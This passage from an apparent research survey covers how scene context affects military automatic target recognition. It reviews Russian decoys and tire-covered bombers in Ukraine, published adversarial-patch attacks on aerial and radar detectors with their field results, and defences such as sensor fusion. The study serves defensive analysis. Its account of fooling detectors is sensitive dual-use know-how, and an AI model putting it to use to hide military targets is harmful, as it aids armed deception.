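Later work kept context as a separate input and showed how strongly it can change an answer. George, Banerjee and Moore (2018) gave a hypothetical example in *Context Exploitation using Hierarchical Bayesian Models*, written for the US Missile Defense Agency. A sensor reports Russian bombers with 80% confidence, once over Kiev and once over New York. They suggested that a sensible operator might correct the figure to 90% for Kiev and 0.01% for New York.

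If the sensor's 80% assumes even prior odds, its report multiplies the odds of a target by 4. The corrected figures then imply prior odds of about 2 to 1 over Kiev and 1 to 40,000 over New York. Raising the New York figure to 50% would take evidence that multiplied the odds by 40,000. Strong context removes many false alarms, but it also makes a surprise attack harder to detect. George and colleagues partly addressed this by designing their model not to overrule a sensor that reports high certainty.

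An invented test case for the model had three types of warhead and three countries. The sensor had identified one warhead in the image but could not distinguish between the three types for another, so it gave each type 33%. The probability of one type fell to 15.5% if the image came from a country that rarely used it, and rose to 66.7% if the image came from a country that often launched it with the warhead already identified. The sensor reading was the same in both cases, so an analyst who picked the wrong country would get a very different answer.

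The type of scene also changed the model's answer for everyday photographs. The model had to identify a blurry object beside a dog as another dog, a cat or a pair of skis. The probability of skis was 0.65% if the photograph counted as an animal picture and 64% if it counted as a sports picture. George and colleagues chose the sensor readings themselves, so these figures illustrate the method and do not measure its accuracy.

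Bosch, Nassar and colleagues (2020), in *Contextual Sense Making by Fusing Scene Classification, Detections, and Events*, built a system for video from drones and other aircraft. One network sorted each frame into types such as "water" or "high altitude", and the result changed the settings of a second network that detected objects. When the first network found no water, the second reported a boat only if its confidence was at least 90%. This has the same effect as multiplying the odds of a boat by 1/9 and keeping an ordinary cutoff of 50%. The system would therefore report a boat on a trailer only if the picture was very clear.

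This system kept context only partly separate. The second network also processed whole frames, so it may already have learned to expect water around boats, in which case the rule would count the water twice. Bosch and colleagues called the combination promising but did not report scores with and without it.

### Remove the context, separate it, or leave it to the network

Some researchers want to remove the surroundings altogether. The best support comes from Shaya's networks, which identified more vehicles correctly in new scenes after he blanked out the ground. *Learning Object-Centric Representations in SAR Images with Multi-Level Feature Fusion* (2025) describes a network that learns to separate target from clutter in a radar image without outlines drawn in advance. The reasoning is that a model will generalize better if it relies on information from the target.

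The weakness of this position is that it discards lasting links along with accidental ones. When Xiao and colleagues trained a network on objects with random backgrounds, it did worse on ordinary photographs. The value of the surroundings also depends on the task. Shaya's networks had to identify which of 40 road vehicles was in an image, and the ground offered little lasting information because nearly any truck can park on nearly any asphalt. But when the task is to decide whether a bright spot is a vehicle at all, steep slopes and open water are good reasons to reject it. A system like IES/BTI, with more than half of its detections possibly false, could hardly do without that evidence.

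Others would leave the decision to the network, as Li and colleagues did with SARATR-X. *SAR-RAG* (2026) describes a system that searches a database for similar examples and gives them to a large model that handles both images and text. The examples are meant to make up for the shortage of labeled radar images by supplying the likely classes and the spatial context.

A network can learn combinations that simple multiplication gets wrong, such as a blurry shape being weaker evidence beside a hedge. But training rewards it equally for relying on hedges and on the spots where the data collectors parked the vehicles. Retrieval has the same problem, because a search that compares whole images may return vehicles that stood on similar grass, and the database reflects what its makers happened to photograph. However, an engineer can inspect the retrieved examples and replace the database without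 retraining the model, which is not possible with associations stored in a network's weights.

For military targets at unfamiliar sites, keeping context as a separate input is the strongest of the three positions. It preserves lasting links between targets and their surroundings, and people can see and correct the context figures. It works only if the part of the system that judges the target receives little or none of the background, and if somebody keeps the figures up to date.

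Updating them is easier than it sounds, because the denominator of each ratio describes empty ground and can be estimated without finding any tanks. When the recognizer moves to the farmland, its operators can set the context evidence to 1, so that tracks have no effect, and then count how many spots have tracks. There are 20 empty spots for every tank, so nearly all the spots they count will be empty, and about 80% will have tracks. Dividing the old figure for tanks, 50%, by 80% gives context evidence of about 0.6. The reported probability then falls from 50% to 11%, close to the correct 9%.

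## Decoys and camouflage that exploit surroundings

An opponent can also arrange the surroundings on purpose. It can put a false target where a real one would belong, such as a dummy fighter on an airfield. It can put a real target where the recognizer doesn't expect one, such as a tank far from any hedge or track. Or it can change only something near the target, for example by laying a patterned sheet beside a truck.

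A dummy fighter works mainly by imitating the shape of an aircraft, so it could fool a person or a recognizer that sees only the target with the background removed. Placing it on an airfield adds to the effect if the recognizer uses context, because an apron raises the estimated odds of a fighter equally whether the aircraft is real or a dummy.

Moving a real target to an unexpected place helps it evade a recognizer only if the recognizer relies on the background, whether or not that reliance is justified. For example, IES/BTI would have missed any tank in one of its no-go areas.

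Changing something near the target can fool a recognizer as long as pixels outside the target can influence its answer. Researchers study this with detectors, which are recognizers that also mark where each object is. They keep a trained detector's weights fixed and adjust the colors of a pattern, called an adversarial patch, step by step until the detector's scores fall. *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection* (Lee and Kolter, 2019) describes a patch that caused the detector YOLOv3 to miss nearly every object in a picture, even objects far from the patch. The detector could not have learned to associate the pattern with empty scenes, because researchers calculated it after training. A detector could therefore do well on tests that swap backgrounds and still be vulnerable to a patch.

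### Paint, dummies and tires in the war in Ukraine

Around the summer and fall of 2023, Russia painted fighter silhouettes on the concrete of several air bases. The Aviationist's *Russian Helicopters Land On Painted Decoy Fighter Silhouettes Undermining Deception Attempt* (2024) says they were meant to deceive Ukrainian drones "that rely on basic cameras for image recognition of aircraft shapes". This description could refer to software that recognizes aircraft or to a pilot watching a blurry video feed. The article adds that the tactic had probably prevented some attacks, which is a judgment rather than a measurement.

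British defense intelligence reported on the silhouettes in its public updates. According to Ukrinform's *Russia applying decoy to save warplanes from Ukrainian strikes*, one update described them at Kirovskoe airfield in occupied Crimea and at least 12 other bases. The update added that Russian helicopters regularly landed on the silhouettes, "completely undermining the deception attempt" and revealing how many real aircraft the bases had.

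The landings would expose the silhouettes to an analyst who compares satellite images from different days. A drone that arrives when no helicopter is there lacks that evidence, so the British verdict applies more to intelligence analysts than to drones. Paint is also a poor imitation for other sensors. It would not look like an aircraft in a radar image because it has no height or metal corners.

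Ukrinform's *Russian aircraft, vessels remain vulnerable despite concealment* reports a British list of other Russian methods, including dummy aircraft, tires on wings and black paint on the bows and sterns of Black Sea Fleet ships. Forces News' *Pretend planes and silhouettes of subs* shows a Kilo-class submarine in port with a painted silhouette next to it. The dummies and silhouettes are false targets in believable places. The black paint changes how a real ship looks but leaves it in its usual surroundings, so it does not exploit reliance on background.

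The tires on bombers also change the target itself. Satellite images from August 2023 showed them on the wings and fuselage of a Tu-95 bomber at Engels air base. Observers suggested they were meant to confuse image-matching missiles, break up the aircraft's infrared signature, shield it from drones, or make it harder to see at night. Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, supported the first explanation. According to Business Insider, she said at a Washington think tank that with tires on the wings, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane".

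The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* treated Moore's remark as confirmation. But Moore was talking about computer vision models in general, and an image-matching missile may work differently, since it compares its camera's view with a stored picture. Tires could spoil the match if the stored picture predates them, though less so if it also includes the apron and buildings around the bomber. An earlier War Zone article said it was unknown how well the tires worked, and Moore's remark does not change that.

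RBC-Ukraine reported that Russian personnel at Engels also painted a silhouette of a Tu-95 with tires on it. They evidently expected the enemy to have learned that real bombers now carried tires.

Little is public about how much the attacking drones relied on trained recognizers. According to Janes, human operators probably took over to guide the drones to their targets in Ukraine's June 2025 strike on Russian bomber bases. Ukraine's security service said some drones lost their signal and continued "using artificial intelligence along a preplanned route". That could mean a program recognized the bombers, or only that it steered the drones to a point people had chosen in advance. In the second case, a decoy would have had to fool the people who planned the route.

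### Patterns on and around vehicles

*Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection* (2020) was, to its writers' knowledge, the first work on using adversarial patches to hide objects in aerial images, but it tested the patches only digitally.

In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2021), Du, Chen and colleagues trained YOLOv3 to find cars from above, then calculated one pattern for a car's roof and another for strips on the ground around the car. They tested the patterns first by pasting them into photographs, then by printing them and filming three cars from the tenth floor of a building and from a drone at 60 meters. The table shows how much of the detector's original score for a car remained.

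| Test | Pattern on the roof | Pattern around the car |
|---|---|---|
| Random pattern, pasted into street photographs | 71% | 78% |
| Calculated pattern, pasted into street photographs | 29% | 19% |
| Calculated pattern, printed, gray car parked in sun | 25% | 43% |
| Calculated pattern, printed, white car parked in sun | 29% | 75% |

In the digital test, the pattern around the car worked better than the one on the roof, although it covered none of the car. In the street, the roof pattern worked better. The surrounding pattern still lowered one car's score there from 0.914 to 0.288, well below the 0.5 cutoff that Du and colleagues used for detections, but its effect varied a lot between two cars parked in the same light.

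Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, suggest one reason is that a roof pattern stays in the same position relative to the car, while strips on the ground lose their effect if the car stops slightly out of place or something hides part of them. This is plausible, but they did not test it separately. They report the same field results as Du and colleagues, whom they cite, so the two papers amount to one field test.

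Woo and Lee's new digital results show how much an unremarkable object near a car can affect detection. The detector's average precision, which falls when it misses cars or raises false alarms, was 56.2% on unaltered photographs, 27.3% with random strips around the cars, and 7.5% with calculated ones. Random strips alone therefore produced about three fifths of the drop seen with calculated strips. Woo and Lee attribute the drop mainly to the calculated patterns. That fits their other measure, the fall in each car's score, which was 21% for random strips and 86% for calculated ones, but not average precision. The random strips may have hurt the detector because it relies on ordinary road around a car, or because pasting leaves hard edges. A test with strips of copied asphalt could distinguish the two.

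### A desert test with no successes

Researchers at the policy institute RAND had much less success outdoors. In *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) calculated patterns to fool four versions of a detector, one of them trained on drone pictures of a Humvee, a military vehicle. On digital pictures, the larger pattern cut this version's average precision from 71% to 2%, while a random pattern of the same size made no difference.

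The Humvee was usually still among the detector's guesses, although this result makes the pattern look like nearly perfect camouflage. The detector's average recall, which measures how many of the real vehicles appear anywhere among its guesses, fell only from 77% to 73%. The pattern's main effect was to fill the picture with false detections. Average precision alone does not show whether a pattern hides a vehicle or creates phantom ones.

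Hartnett and colleagues then had a drone film a Jeep driving around a desert property in California, mostly from 400 feet (about 120 meters). They attached printed patterns to the Jeep or laid them on the ground along its route. In 22 video sequences, they found no frame in which a pattern worked as intended. Close-up phone photographs of the prints still triggered false detections, so printing had not destroyed the patterns. They probably failed in the drone video because of a change in scale. In a digital example, shrinking either the pattern or the picture to 89.5% of its original size eliminated the effect.

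The results of the two field tests do not contradict each other. Du and colleagues knew the detector fully and calculated their patterns from photographs of the same street and car park, taken from heights of 40 to 60 meters. Hartnett and colleagues used patterns calculated from other collections and filmed from about twice that height or more. They acknowledged that their detectors were weak, and the version trained on satellite pictures had an average precision of only 5% before any attack. The comparison suggests that a pattern can work when the attacker knows the detector, the place and the viewing height, but it does not show which of these matters most.

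### Aircraft on a patterned background

The strongest results for altered surroundings come from model aircraft. Lian, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *CBA*, left the aircraft uncovered and changed only the ground directly around them. They tested 18 model aircraft at 1:400 scale with 20 detectors. On the unaltered scene, the detectors' average confidence ranged from 71% to nearly 100%. When the aircraft stood on a pattern computed to fool the detector being tested, at least ten detectors found no aircraft.

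An attacker seldom knows which detector the enemy uses, so the results on unknown detectors matter more. A pattern calculated against one small detector, YOLOv5n, hid all 18 aircraft from seven other detectors. One calculated against the older YOLOv2 worked poorly on other detectors. Lian and colleagues also placed patches of the same size, made by an earlier method, in the same positions. These barely changed the detectors' results, so the effect came from the particular pattern and not merely from covering the ground.

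Lian and colleagues' aircraft results don't measure a gap between digital and physical performance, because the two tests placed the patterns differently. In the digital test, the researchers pasted the patterns beside the aircraft, while in the physical test they stood model aircraft on them. Unlike the cars, the aircraft seemed better hidden in the physical test. In the digital test, average precision stayed between 29% and 75% of its original level, even against the detector used to make the pattern.

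Scale is the main reason for caution. A sheet of paper under a model is flat, clean and complete, while a full-size version would have to cover at least as much ground as the aircraft and would be obvious to a person. Woo and Lee mention one attempt to address this, a 2025 background pattern designed to balance its effect against its area. The field tests described here used ordinary cars, a Jeep and small models, not tanks or full-size warplanes.

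Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, show why such tests need a control. They put adversarial patterns on vehicle roofs in a simulator and compared each with an ordinary decal of the same size. The patterns made detectors miss 2.9% to 6.8% of vehicles, but the ordinary decals made them miss 1.1% to 4.9%. Between half and nine tenths of the patterns' apparent success came from simply having an object on the roof. Du and colleagues tested random patterns digitally but not outdoors, so their field figures may include some of this effect.

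Shrestha and colleagues also photographed two die-cast vehicles with and without the printed pattern. In the 21 pairs within the simulated range of heights, the pattern never caused a miss. With no successes in 21 trials, the 95% upper limit on the true rate *p* comes from (1 − *p*)²¹ = 0.05, which gives 13.3%. The rate in simulation was 12.1%, and a pattern with that rate would fail in all 21 trials about one time in fifteen, so the result cannot show that the pattern works worse in print than in simulation. In simulation, the pattern's success rate against a network that labels each pixel fell from 69% at heights of 19 to 30 meters to under 4% at 50 to 63 meters.

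### Altered clutter in radar images

Many radar recognizers use the ground around a vehicle, so an attacker may do better by changing the ground. *SRAW-Attack* (2026) takes this approach by slightly distorting a radar image, allowing larger distortions in the clutter than on the vehicle, partly because people are less likely to notice them there. Its Grad-CAM maps highlighted the background more than the target. This attack comes closer than the car patterns to exploiting the fault in MSTAR, though Grad-CAM maps are weak evidence on their own.

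But the attack changes the finished image, which *Realistic Scatterer Based Adversarial Attacks on SAR Image Classifiers* (2023) argues is hardly feasible in war because the attacker would have to break into the enemy's radar system. An attacker with that much access could do more damage in simpler ways, as Hartnett and colleagues point out about digital attacks in general. The 2023 paper instead considers placing a few reflecting objects near the vehicle and calculates the radar image they would produce. This is a more realistic way to alter the surroundings, but the resulting images are still simulated.

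Reflectors might cause errors even in a recognizer that hasn't learned a background shortcut, as echoes from walls and trees may have done in Shaya's tests at new sites. To show that an attack exploits a learned link between target and ground, researchers would need to compare its effects on a network trained on whole chips and one trained on varied backgrounds.

### How defenders can respond

**Several sensors.** In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a RAND team led by Li Ang Zhang imagined an enemy hiding a valuable asset from cameras, radar and radio interception at once. It concluded that combining sensors reduces the risk from adversarial attacks. The benefit depends on the rule for combining them. Suppose a painted aircraft fools the camera 80% of the time and the radar 5% of the time. Suppose also that a pattern hides a real aircraft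 from the camera 80% of the time, while the radar misses it 5% of the time. If the two sensors' errors are independent:

| Rule | Accepts the painted aircraft | Finds the hidden aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 80% | 20% |
| Camera and radar must agree | 4% | 19% |
| Either one is enough | 81% | 96% |

Requiring both sensors to agree on a target protects against decoys but not camouflage, and accepting a detection from either sensor does the reverse. A defender who expects both decoys and camouflage needs to look more closely whenever the sensors disagree.

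Watching a target over time can expose a decoy. The best real example is the painted fighters that helicopters landed on, though the British identified them by having people study satellite images, not by using a program. Woo and Lee suggest that software could look for odd changes in a detector's scores between video frames, but they did not test this. Extra frames don't help much if the detector makes the same mistake in each. In the street test, the roof pattern cut the moving white car's score to 29% of its original value, the same as when the car was parked in the sun. Changing the camera's height may help more, since the RAND patterns lost their effect after a small change in scale.

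In the RAND scenario, analysts confirm each detection before anyone acts on it. This can catch a dummy or a phantom vehicle, but not a hidden one, because analysts review only what the recognizer detects. Zhang and colleagues, who left decoys for later work, also assume that people can examine only a small part of the incoming data, so an enemy could use many decoys to waste their time. Analysts could also check a random sample of pictures in which the recognizer found nothing, to estimate how often it misses targets.

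Engineers can add pictures of tire-covered bombers to the training set. Zhang and colleagues think updating a model against a known trick is often trivial, and that a software update can take hours while retraining people takes weeks. They compare this to the radar contest of the Second World War, in which the side that was quicker to notice and replace a defeated device had the advantage. Xataka On notes that the enemy can simply switch from tires to something else.

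For radar, *Uncertainty-Aware SAR ATR* (2024) uses a network that estimates its own uncertainty to flag images in which an attacker has added reflectors to the vehicle. Because this approach doesn't rely on learning each trick, it could also catch unfamiliar ones, but the network's uncertainty would probably be low for a decoy that looks like a typical target.

Training on varied backgrounds, which Woo and Lee recommend, should help a recognizer find real targets in unexpected places and may help it deal with patterned ground. It would not help against a good dummy, because the dummy has the shape the recognizer has learned to detect.

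An enemy can also influence what the training pictures show. The US National Academies warn that an opponent could use camouflage and deception to corrupt the Air Force's training data, and they call for teams that attack the Air Force's own systems to find such weaknesses. Even correctly labeled pictures of decoys can create a new confound. If every picture of a painted fighter comes from Kirovskoe and every picture of a real one comes from another base, a recognizer can learn that aircraft at Kirovskoe are fake and ignore real fighters that land there.
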